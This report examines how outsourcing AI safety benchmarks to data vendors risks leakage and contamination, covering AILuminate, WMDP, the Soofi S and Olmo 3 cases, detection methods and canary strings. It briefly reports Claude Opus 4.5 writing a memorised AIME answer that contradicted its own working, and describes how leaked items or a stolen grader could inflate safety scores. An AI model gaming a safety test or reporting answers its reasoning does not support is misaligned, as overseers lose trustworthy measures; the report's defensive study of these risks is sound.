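# Integrity risks when AI safety benchmarks are outsourced to data vendors

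## How an AI safety benchmark is built and what vendors do in it

An AI safety benchmark measures an AI model's dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour using a fixed set of items (individual questions, prompts or tasks) and a scoring rule. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model and publish scores when they release it. Regulators have started to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points out that under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

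Organisations that want an AI safety benchmark often pay others to make parts of it. The commissioner is the laboratory, institute or public body that orders the work. Vendors are the outside companies that write the items, label model responses, host the benchmark or score it. Some vendors also sell training data to the developers whose models the benchmark will measure. The validity of the final score therefore depends partly on work that the commissioner never sees.

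A benchmark has four working parts: the items, the reference answers, the grader and the test environment. The grader, which can be a person, a simple matching program or another AI model, scores each response against the reference answers, which can also be labels or rubrics. The test environment is the software that gives the model the items and records its responses; for a model that acts as an agent, it may be a whole simulated computer with files and tools. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish these parts, the benchmark's content, from its design, which is the account of what the test should measure and the evidence that it does. A commissioner can keep the design in-house and still buy most of the content.

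### Two kinds of safety test

A dangerous-capability test measures what harmful things a model can do, so a high score is a bad result. One example is WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, chosen to test knowledge closely related to hazardous information without revealing that information. Academics and paid technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The question set cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. Researchers from universities, the nonprofits Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, and the data vendor Scale AI co-wrote the paper.

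A behaviour test measures what a model tends to do, such as refuse harmful requests, and a high score is a good result. One example is AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry nonprofit MLCommons. It gives a chatbot prompts from twelve hazard categories, counts the responses that break a written policy, and converts the count into a grade from Poor to Excellent (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025).

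A safety benchmark can rank two models in the opposite order from an ordinary ability test. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5 and GPT-2. GPT-5 is better at nearly everything, but it may still do worse on a safety test because GPT-2 is too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

### From order to score

Ghosh and colleagues describe their purchasing in some detail, so AILuminate can serve as the running case.

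Work starts with a specification. An open MLCommons working group defined the hazard categories and, for each one, what an acceptable response may contain and what counts as a violation. It also defined two types of hypothetical user. One is naive and asks for harmful help outright, while the other knows a little about safety training and disguises the request with a misleading story. The prompt suppliers had no special control over this step. The commissioner saw all of it, and so did some developers of the graded models, since the author list includes employees of Google and Meta.

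MLCommons then invited six of more than 25 candidate suppliers to submit full proposals and be interviewed. Six of its members scored the proposals on criteria such as method, previous work and cost. Three companies won, and each wrote about a third of the prompts. At this point MLCommons could judge only the companies, not the people who would write the prompts. The vendor chooses those writers, and a commissioner usually knows only what the vendor chooses to share about them.

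A safety benchmark could also recruit question writers the way Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, did. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, each submitted with a name and an institution, so the organisers knew who wrote each one. About 13,000 questions that several leading models answered incorrectly went on to two rounds of human review, and 2,500 became the public test. Models also fail questions whose reference answers are wrong, so the reviewers had to catch errors that the first filter could not. However, because the vendor, Scale AI, was also an organiser, there was little separation between vendor and commissioner.

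The commissioner does not see the supplier write the prompts. MLCommons asked for novel prompts, spread evenly over hazards and user types, and allowed variants of a single seed prompt as long as they were not essentially the same. The supplier had to declare, for every prompt, whether a language model had generated or translated any part of it. This is a sensible requirement, but the declaration is still only the supplier's word. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines 26 benchmarks for ways they could mislead. It names the science test GPQA as a case where crowd workers may have used language models without telling the benchmark's creators.

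MLCommons took ownership of all prompts and their labels on delivery, and its contracts barred suppliers from licensing the data to several parties. According to the checklist in Ghosh and colleagues' appendix, it did not search the web for copies of the prompts. The commissioner cannot tell from a contract whether drafts remain on a writer's laptop or in the vendor's systems. Leakage, meaning items reaching people or systems that should not have them, can begin there.

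Review is the commissioner's main chance to inspect the delivered prompts. MLCommons examined them for variety, length and coverage, and fifteen volunteers each checked 30 to 50 for realism. The volunteers therefore checked at most 750 prompts across four languages, while the English sets alone contain 24,000. A check of this size will find a widespread fault but can easily miss a rare one. If one prompt in a thousand were defective, a random sample of 750 would include a defective one only about half the time, and the volunteer would still have to recognise it.

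People label, or annotate, the data at different points in different tests. The writer of a multiple-choice question marks the right option while writing it. For AILuminate, MLCommons hired two further companies whose annotators read model responses and marked each as a violation or not. Three annotators judged each response, and the majority decided. The vendor controls who the annotators are and how long they spend, while the commissioner sees the labels and how often the three disagreed. MLCommons also used the labels to train the AI models that do the grading, so an annotator's misreading of the policy can spread from one response to every response like it. Ghosh and colleagues list clearer instructions and more annotators per response among the things to improve.

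MLCommons hosts the test on its own software and keeps the 12,000 official prompts confidential. Developers can request a separate practice set of the same size. The official prompts still reach the developer of a commercial model, because the model runs on the developer's servers. Truong and colleagues note that each call to the model has to include the full item, which the developer may log. When a vendor hosts the test, the commissioner may see very little of it. Truong and colleagues put Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards in this category. Scale publishes rankings and broad task categories, but not the datasets or thresholds.

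In the last step, a group of AI models grades each response. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts, because a developer who had the grader could use it to filter out its own chatbot's failing answers. The score is the percentage of responses that the grader marks as violations. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system, the worse of the two best-performing small open models. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, and a ratio of 3 or more earns Poor. Excellent instead requires the score itself to be no more than 0.1%. On 12,000 prompts that is twelve responses, so a dozen mistaken verdicts can decide whether a model gets the top grade.

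### Who the vendors are

Ghosh and colleagues identify their three suppliers only as "core prompt suppliers". The companies below are major data vendors, but not necessarily the ones that supplied prompts for AILuminate.

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to produce training data and evaluate models. About 91% of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models, and its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, a Chinese summary of reporting based on a financial document. Roughly two thirds of revenue goes to the contractors. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, and *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), presents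 evaluation and further training of models as parts of one service. Mercor also wants Chinese developers as customers and plans to open an Asian office next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The company publishes its own leaderboards. Its *APEX Benchmarks* cover professional work such as law, accounting and software engineering, and appear alongside public tests that Mercor has extended with new tasks.

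Scale AI is older and better known, and has long served OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Its valuation passed $29 billion when Meta invested in 2025. It also builds systems for public bodies, and Mohamed's *The Anatomy of AI Deployment* describes a framework it uses with government partners. Surge AI specialises in expert judgements of which model response is better, and Handshake AI recruits through a network of academics.

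Data vendors' core business used to be labelling pictures and sentences. According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a feature from a Chinese business site, laboratories now want tasks, simulated environments for a model to work in, and programs that verify the result. A modern benchmark also consists of tasks, an environment and a scoring rule, so training products now resemble benchmarks, and the same experts can make both.

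### Which way an error pushes the score

For a commissioner, whether an error makes a model look safer or more dangerous matters more than the size of the error. The same fault can do either, depending on the kind of test. For example, contamination occurs when test items or close copies of them are in a model's training data. A model that has trained on the prompts of a behaviour test can learn to refuse those prompts and still comply with others, so it looks safer than it is. But if the model has memorised the answers to a dangerous-capability test, it looks more dangerous than it is. The table gives the usual direction of error for this and other faults.

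| Fault | Behaviour test (high score is good news) | Dangerous-capability test (high score is bad news) |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the training data | Looks safer than it is | Looks more dangerous than it is |
| Wording gives the answer away | Looks safer | Looks more dangerous |
| Wrong reference answers | Good behaviour loses points: looks less safe | Real knowledge loses points: looks less dangerous |
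| Grader too lenient | Harmful responses pass: looks safer | Wrong answers pass: looks more dangerous |
| Grader too strict | Harmless responses fail: looks less safe | Right answers fail: looks less dangerous |

False alarms waste money and time, but false reassurance is worse, and on a dangerous-capability test it can come from faults that sound harmless, such as wrong reference answers. Suppose a test has four options per question, like WMDP, and a share e of its reference answers is wrong. A model that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest has an expected score of (1 − e)k + (1 − k)/4, if the errors are unrelated to which questions it knows. The errors therefore lower the expected score more for models that know more. With a tenth of the reference answers wrong, a model that knows nothing is still expected to score 25%, but one that knows everything drops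 from 100% to 90%. A developer that had promised extra safeguards above 92% would not have to apply them even to a model that knew every answer.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, whereas a high score does not prove a model unsafe, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, but wrong reference answers also produce low scores, so a low score may not show that the model lacks the knowledge.

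MLCommons tuned the grader to miss as few violations as possible and accepted that it would flag many harmless responses. The grader is just as strict with the reference models, so much of this bias cancels out in the ratio, but it still affects the Excellent grade, which is based on the raw percentage. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. In those benchmarks, a grading mistake about a rude remark changes the result as much as one about nerve gas.

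### Accident, carelessness and intent

Any of these faults can occur without bad intent. McGregor and colleagues borrowed their method from information security but replaced the term "threat", which implies an attacker, with "failure mode", which covers any way a benchmark could mislead the people who rely on it. Developers who break MLCommons' testing rules can likewise be permanently banned, whether or not they meant to break them.

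The cause of labelling errors affects how easily they can be found. Suppose three annotators label each response, and each makes honest mistakes on 10% of responses, independently of the others. Their majority vote is then wrong less than 3% of the time. If they instead carelessly paste in the verdict of the same chatbot, which is also wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the commissioner sees perfect agreement. Someone who alters labels on purpose can do more damage with far fewer errors by changing only the labels that decide a grade, and a random check will probably miss them.

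## How test items get into training data and what that does to scores

Most measurements of contamination come from tests of reasoning, coding and science, not from safety benchmarks. Items from both kinds of test leak in much the same ways, because the same kinds of people write them and the same web crawls collect them. How much contamination changes refusal rates is less certain, because the experiments measured correct answers.

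### Routes into the training data

Public posting is the best-documented route. Developers train on text and code from the web, so anything on a public page may end up in the next model's training data. Sometimes the material is public before the test exists. SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, has models fix real bugs from open-source projects, which many developers already train on. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce, for some tasks, the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it.

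This leak affected a safety measure too. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says that the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the company's Medium risk level for model autonomy. Contamination therefore made models more likely to be rated riskier than they were. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero et al., 2024) describes a public database where researchers have been pooling evidence of such leaks.

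A public item can also spoil a test without entering the training data, because a model that can search the web may find the question and its answer while taking the test. Scale Labs, the research arm of the vendor Scale AI, found that this happened for about 3% of questions on three tests, including Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. The source was often Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets.

Testing itself sends items to the developer's servers. Researchers have documented this exposure, but not that developers trained on the items. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms, unlike those for the API, let OpenAI train on what users typed in. These 90 papers exposed an estimated 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, and some researchers sent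 the labels too. The estimate assumes that a paper used a whole dataset if it didn't say how many samples it used. The breakdown by task has two entries for AI safety and ethics. Balloccu and colleagues also point out that the items arrived wrapped in instructions or slightly altered, so OpenAI would have had trouble filtering them out if it had tried.

The other three routes are plausible because the opportunity exists, but the case for them isn't based on measurements. Thieves could take items from a vendor, and Mercor has already had a data breach. A stolen item changes a score only if it then reaches somebody's training data, for example because the thief posts or sells it.

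A vendor could also sell similar items to a developer as training data. An exclusivity clause like the one in MLCommons' contracts covers the delivered prompts, but it may not cover new prompts that the same writers produce from nearly the same instructions.

Contractors may also reuse their own work. A chemist who writes test questions in March and training questions in May will probably return to the same few topics, and may paste in an old draft to save time. If the two orders come through different vendors, neither vendor can notice the overlap.

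Resale and reuse will usually produce semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test item in different words, or just more items of the same type, rather than word-for-word copies. The damage from outsourcing therefore depends a good deal on whether training on these duplicates and similar items raises scores.

### The GPQA rewordings in Soofi S

A German consortium disclosed a case of benchmark contamination in July 2026. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters. In the second phase of training, the team added reworded questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Other developers do this too, and the team meant to use only the questions that each benchmark's makers had set aside for training. For four of the 25 benchmarks, however, reworded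 test questions also got in. The four included GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with 198 questions (Liquid AI, *GPQA Diamond*), and TruthfulQA, which is closer to a behaviour test because it measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% (64 correct answers) to 43.4% (86). Reworded questions from all 25 benchmarks, including GPQA, made up only about 0.05% of the data for that phase.

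The leak's share of the 11-point rise is hard to determine. Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, scored 33.8%, close to where Soofi S started. But Soofi S also beat Nemotron on a separate suite of held-out English tests, 41.4% to 34.7%, so its training data probably did improve some of its abilities. Droste and colleagues credit the gains in reasoning and science mainly to the reasoning-heavy data in the second phase. The leaked questions also entered in that phase, so the timing of the rise fits either explanation. Retraining the model without the leaked questions would be the cleanest way to separate the two.

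GPQA Diamond no longer separates the leading models, and Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists it as archived, with a top score of 95.45%. The case is still useful because it was ordinary, with no theft and no intent to cheat. The consortium had its own people handling the data and documented its sources in unusual detail, yet reworded questions still got into the training data. If a commissioner's items reached a less open developer, the commissioner would be unlikely to find out.

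### Copies and semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Olmo 3 is one of the few capable models with public training data, so outsiders can search that data directly for test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched 1% of its main training data, sampled proportionally across sources, and all of the data from its later fine-tuning stages.

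Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage. Olmo 3's makers had used ZebraLogic to evaluate the model. Its score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, which the researchers attribute to the copies. They may be right, but the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, and they found no copies in that stage's data, so a rise alone is weak evidence of a leak.

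One study found semantic duplicates in training data for 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of 468 problems from programming competitions. That figure comes from checking the 100 closest matches for each problem, and it drops to 28.4% if only the closest match is checked. It could be too high, because a language model judged the matches and the definition of a duplicate included texts that cover only part of a problem. It could also be too low, because the study searched only 1% of the main training data. The results varied a lot between tests. Every problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had a semantic duplicate, whereas the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning test, had none.

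Other developers can inherit these duplicates. Soofi S, for example, trained on several Olmo 3 collections, including a pool of code from one of the datasets where Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of MBPP. Microsoft AI (2026) avoided open training datasets for its model MAI-Thinking-1 and removed test items from its own pretraining data. The model may well be less contaminated as a result, but outsiders cannot check. Spiesberger and colleagues could find the duplicates in Olmo 3's data only because its developers published that data, and warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is worse than other models.

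To find out whether duplicates affect scores, the researchers also trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 further on one half of a test and measured it on both halves. Some runs used exact copies of the test items, and others used semantic duplicates. The researchers also gave the model a different test from the same field, to see whether it had become better at the subject or only at the benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

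| Test | Before | Trained on | Half it trained on | Half it never saw | Different test, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR | 66.0 | Semantic duplicates (most elaborate kind) | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
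| MBPP | 46.4 | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

Training on half of the MuSR murder mysteries raised the score on both halves by more than 20 points but hardly changed the score on a different set of detective puzzles. The model seems to have learned how MuSR mysteries work, and not much about solving mysteries in general. Training on texts that an automatic measure rated as only similar to MuSR items had almost no effect.

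The coding result is less clear. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on unseen MBPP items by 7 points, but it also raised the score on HumanEval, a different coding test, by 12, so some of the gain looks like real learning. In all of these runs, the model also trained on reasoning that a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written for each question. Some of the gain probably came from those explanations, and on MuSR, explanations from a better model did lead to better performance.

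A dose of half the benchmark is also far more than a normal leak, so the researchers tried a smaller one. They mixed 500 semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR items into 10,000 training examples and compared the result with a model trained only on clean examples. The contaminated model scored 66.4% on the 125 items, while the clean model scored 50.0% on the whole test. The gap is 16.4 points by the paper's table, although its text gives 12. On the unseen half, the contaminated model scored 54.4%, which is 4.4 points above the clean model's whole-test score. With so few items, a 4.4-point gap could easily be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment on another model, Qwen3, the gain on leaked items held up but the gain on unseen items disappeared.

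Spiesberger and colleagues overstate how realistic their smaller dose is. They took the rate of duplicates per item from MBPP, whose exercises are so simple that the web is full of equivalents, and applied it to murder mysteries, for which they had found no natural duplicates. A specialised safety test is probably more like the mysteries. Its items would have few accidental duplicates on the web, so most of the contamination would have to come from people who had worked on the test.

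### When the model has to write the answer

WMDP and GPQA are multiple-choice tests. In other tests, the model has to write something, such as a working program or a reply to a harmful request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination of these tests in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, so they knew how many copies each model had seen. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with written solutions.

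Including up to ten copies of the test in the training data made little difference to the number of problems solved. At around 100 copies the score rose sharply, and at the highest numbers of copies it reached its ceiling. The largest model had 344 million parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens (word fragments), so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. A leaked test would never make up that much of a modern model's data, but larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold for a leading model could be much lower than 2%.

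The contaminated models had learned almost nothing else. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the models solved practically none of them. This looks like the opposite of the result for Olmo 3, where training on reworded items helped with the originals. One likely reason is that the small models could hardly solve any MATH problems to begin with, so they could only recite what they had memorized, while Olmo 3 already solved two thirds of the mysteries and trained on worked reasoning that it could apply elsewhere. The Olmo 3 experiments are probably the better guide for the models that developers now test.

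Reciting a long answer is harder than reciting a short one because one wrong token can throw the model off. If it stays on course with a probability of 99% at each token, it gets through a 15-token solution 86% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. The real probabilities change as the model goes along, since it becomes surer of a text the more of it has gone by. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token number t (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token) is roughly

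E + A / t^α

Here E is the minimum loss, A sets the model's initial uncertainty, and α sets how quickly that uncertainty falls. The sum of the losses determines the probability of reciting the whole solution. If E is well above zero, the sum keeps growing with length and the probability shrinks exponentially. With heavy contamination, E falls to nearly zero. If α is also greater than 1, the sum levels off, and the model can recite a solution of any length. If α is 1 or less, it can recite short solutions but will make errors in long ones.

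Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, matters for the same reason. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40 for models trained on 1,000 copies, and by a factor of about two for models trained on ten or fewer.

Further training can reduce the effect of a leak. When the researchers continued training on fresh web text, the advantage from contamination shrank. When they fine-tuned the models on MATH's training set, the clean models got better at predicting the test solutions, but models that had seen more than ten copies got worse. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made those models forget what they had memorised.

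All this is somewhat reassuring for safety tests that require a model to carry out a long task, but not for refusal tests. A refusal is short, and nearly the same one works for every prompt, so the model has hardly anything to recite.

### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Let c be the share of items that leaked, a the score the model gets on items it has not seen, and m its score on the leaked ones. Then

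observed score = (1 − c)a + cm

Suppose a model answers 40% of unseen items and 95% of leaked items correctly, and a fifth of the test has leaked. Its score is 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.51, which is 11 points higher than it would be without the leak.

A leak adds c(m − a) to a model's score, so the same leak raises a weak model's score more than a strong one's. A model with a true score of 90% would gain only one point. On a dangerous-capability test, a leak therefore tends to make weak models look nearly as dangerous as strong ones.

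The formula also shows that a score alone isn't enough to work out how many questions leaked or how much the model learned from them. If the leak caused the whole rise on GPQA Diamond, c(m − a) was about 0.11 for Soofi S. That value would be the same if every question leaked but the model learned little from each and got 43% right, or if a fifth of them leaked and the model got nearly 90% of those right.

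The sum of 0.51 is too low if training on leaked items also improves performance on the rest of the test, as it did for MuSR. If that gain is g, the score on unseen items becomes a + g, and the observed score becomes (1 − c)(a + g) + cm. With a gain of 5 points, the model in the example scores 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.19 = 0.55, so the inflation is 15 points rather than 11. An auditor who removed every leaked item would still get 45%, above the 40% the model would have scored if nothing had leaked.

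Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that g may not count as inflation. If developers want models that can do every common task, then training on tasks like those in the test is ordinary training, and the higher score is deserved. I partly agree in the case of dangerous-capability tests, because a model that has truly learned to find software flaws is more dangerous, however it learned. But the objection is weaker when results follow the MuSR pattern, in which the skill did not carry over even to another set of detective puzzles.

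The objection is weaker for a behaviour test, because the commissioner wants to know how the model responds to requests that look nothing like the test.

AILuminate counts violations, so a leak lowers the count. If a fraction c of the prompts leaks and a model refuses all of them, its observed violation rate is 1 − c times the true rate. A model exactly as unsafe as the reference system would need half of the 12,000 official prompts to leak before it earned a Very Good grade. But a developer who trained on the practice set might need no leak, if refusals carry over to unseen prompts the way MuSR answers did. The experiments on Olmo 3 did not test refusals, so this is a guess.

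### Ways of detecting contamination

The easiest check is for shared wording. The developer takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each test item, searches the training data for the same runs, and removes any document that contains one. This requires both the items and the training data, which usually belong to different organisations. A public *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* accepts benchmarks for checking, either as an upload or as a link to a public dataset. This is fine for a public test, but a commissioner that uploaded a confidential one would create another copy outside its control.

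Rewording defeats a word-overlap screen. If someone changes every tenth word, no run of more than nine words survives, and a translation leaves nothing to match. Droste and colleagues list such a screen among their remedies, although the questions that caused their problem had been reworded, some possibly in German. Banning the use of any benchmark's test portion as source material would deal with the cause more directly.

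Embedding search can find reworded test items. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The searcher does this for every test item and every training document, then scores each pair by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. A person or a language model then reads the closest matches and decides which are duplicates. In the Olmo 3 data, a substantial portion of the matches above 0.8 were duplicates. This review is necessary because the closest matches for ZebraLogic included many ordinary logic puzzles from the web that were not copies of test items. A test on dangerous chemistry would have the same problem, since every text about a toxin will resemble a question about it.

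This method also needs the training data, so for most commercial models only the developer can use it. It is expensive too, so Spiesberger and colleagues covered only 1% of the main training data. It misses any duplicate that is outside the sample or does not rank among the closest matches.

A tester who cannot see the training data has to work from the model's behaviour. In 2023 Oren and colleagues proposed a statistical test based on the order of the items in a benchmark file. That order is often arbitrary, in which case a model that has never trained on the file should not give it a higher probability than any other order. The tester computes the probability the model gives to the items in their published order and in, say, 99 random shuffles. If the model has not trained on the file, the chance that the published order will be more probable than all 99 shuffles is 1 in 100.

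The method has the advantage of a known false-alarm rate, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It also works only if the model trained on much of the file in its original order, so it might catch a developer who trained on a stolen file but would not catch a contractor who reused ten questions or a vendor who sold reworded questions.

A simpler approach is to give the model the beginning of an item and see whether it can continue the text word for word. This test requires only ordinary access to the model, and a long exact match is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the item. OpenAI found, for example, that models could reproduce the fixes in SWE-bench Verified. A failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the item was absent from the training data. Balloccu and colleagues point out that some commercial models filter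 out text that overlaps heavily with their training data, and that a model can benefit from items it has not memorised completely.

The last method is to write a twin test, a set of new items with the same specification and difficulty. If the model does clearly worse on the new items, it has probably seen the old ones. The tester doesn't need access to training data or token probabilities, but does need good writers and the money to pay them. WMDP cost roughly $50 a question, so a twin with 1,000 questions would cost about $50,000 at the same rate.

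A twin test with few items cannot reliably detect a small leak. If a model gets about half the items right and both tests have 1,000 items, a gap of up to about 4 points could be chance. With 198 items in each, the margin is about 10 points, so a twin of GPQA Diamond would barely have detected Soofi S's full rise. The two tests also have to be equally hard, which is difficult to arrange, and new items can introduce new mistakes. OpenAI had encouraged people to move from SWE-bench Verified to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated that about 30% of the newer test's tasks were broken.

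Comparing two models on both tests partly controls for the difference in difficulty. Soofi S scored slightly higher than Nemotron on HumanEval (73.8% to 72.2%) but lower on LBPP (31.0% to 38.1%), a coding test designed with contamination in mind. A harder test should lower both scores but not normally reverse their order. The reversal would be a good reason to search Soofi S's training data for HumanEval problems, though it does not prove that coding items leaked, because the two models' training data differed in many ways.

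Twin tests can miss contamination when training on some test items also raises scores on unseen items of the same kind. After Olmo 3 had trained on half of MuSR, it scored 87.9% on that half and 87.3% on the other. The unseen half is as good a twin as anyone could write, so a twin test would have missed a rise of more than 20 points. Only a separate set of detective puzzles showed that something was wrong. If a vendor has sold a developer thousands of items in the style of a benchmark, whoever commissioned the benchmark would need to test the same ability in a different format, preferably with items from writers who have never worked for that vendor.

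## Canary strings: marking test data so that leaks can be filtered or traced

Twin tests and searches of training data are ways to look for a leak after it has happened. A commissioner can also prepare for one by adding a unique random string of characters, called a canary string, to the test data. The name comes from the canaries miners took underground to warn them of gas.

A developer can search its training data for a canary string and delete every document that contains it, including any test items in those documents. An outsider, who can't search the training data, can prompt the finished model to produce the string. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, so a model that reproduces it without searching the web must have trained on some text that contained it.

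### The BIG-bench string

The best-known canary string comes from BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that every task in the collection includes it. Other benchmarks then adopted it, often inside a longer string of their own. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the purpose was for developers who filtered for the BIG-bench string to also remove benchmarks they had never heard of. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, has its own string. Anthropic says Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, carries one of these standard strings.

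A string shared by several benchmarks is good for filtering but poor for tracing, because a model that reproduces it could have learned it from any of them. The longer strings solve this if the added part is unique to one benchmark.

At least five well-known models have reproduced the BIG-bench string: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. No published tests appear to cover models released in 2026.

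This does not prove that all five models trained on test items. The string also appears in blog posts about AI evaluation, including posts about which models can reproduce it, so a model could have learned it from those. GPT-4 is the clearest case because there is separate evidence about the test items. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says in a footnote that parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into the training data, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results. A blog post, *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), quotes a test of 19 tasks in which the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four, including one that measures social bias.

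Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, even though Anthropic reports that it dropped documents containing that string or the Alignment Research Center one. Perhaps the filter searched for the exact string and missed copies with different spacing or a line break in the middle. The string could also have entered through data that the filter didn't cover.

### Filtering by string or by question text

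Google removes documents from Gemini's training data if they contain the text of benchmark questions, but it does not filter by canary string. Dave Orr of Google defended this choice in replies to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. Orr considers text matching the stronger method because it should also catch copies without the string, such as a question pasted into a forum thread. Orr admits that the filter is probably imperfect and would personally use both methods.

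The critics' main objection is that Google can only search for benchmarks it has thought of. A canary string would also flag a blog post that contains a model's reasoning about a test problem, even if the post never quotes the problem in full. In *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would filter for both known benchmarks and the string. He leans towards excluding every document with the string, since any of them could contain something relevant to a test.

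Orr is right that people often copy questions without the string, but a search for question text can miss reworded items. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on such items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic filtered training data for canary strings. It also removed documents that contained five or more exact question-answer pairs from a benchmark, or in which more than 40% of the 20-token runs overlapped with a benchmark. Reworded questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, still remained in the data along with solutions. On one AIME problem, the model's working ended in the sum 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671. The model instead wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic now asks people who write public tests, and people who publish models' answers to them,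 to include canary strings.

A canary string lets developers filter out a confidential safety benchmark without seeing its questions, an advantage that the dispute over Gemini leaves out. Google can search for the text of a question only if it has the question, so the commissioner would have to hand over the test to protect it. With a string, MLCommons, for example, could let every developer filter for AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts without showing them a single prompt. The filter would then catch any stolen or carelessly posted file that still contained the string.

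### The 1-in-N test

A model that has trained on a string may be unable to recite it, but ranking the string's probability against those of similar strings can still reveal the training. In *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), researchers trained a small model on financial news plus one extra sentence, "The random number is 281265017". They then compared the probability the model gave this sentence with the probabilities it gave the same sentence with other nine-digit numbers. The true number ranked first. The runner-up differed by one digit and was about 15 times less probable.

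Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, show how to turn such a ranking into a test with a known false-alarm rate. The commissioner draws one string uniformly at random from N candidates, plants it in the data, and later ranks all N by the probability that the model gives them. A model that has never been exposed to the planted string may still give some candidates a higher probability than others, but the draw was independent of those differences. The planted string therefore has a 1/N chance of ranking first and at most a k/N chance of ranking in the top k.

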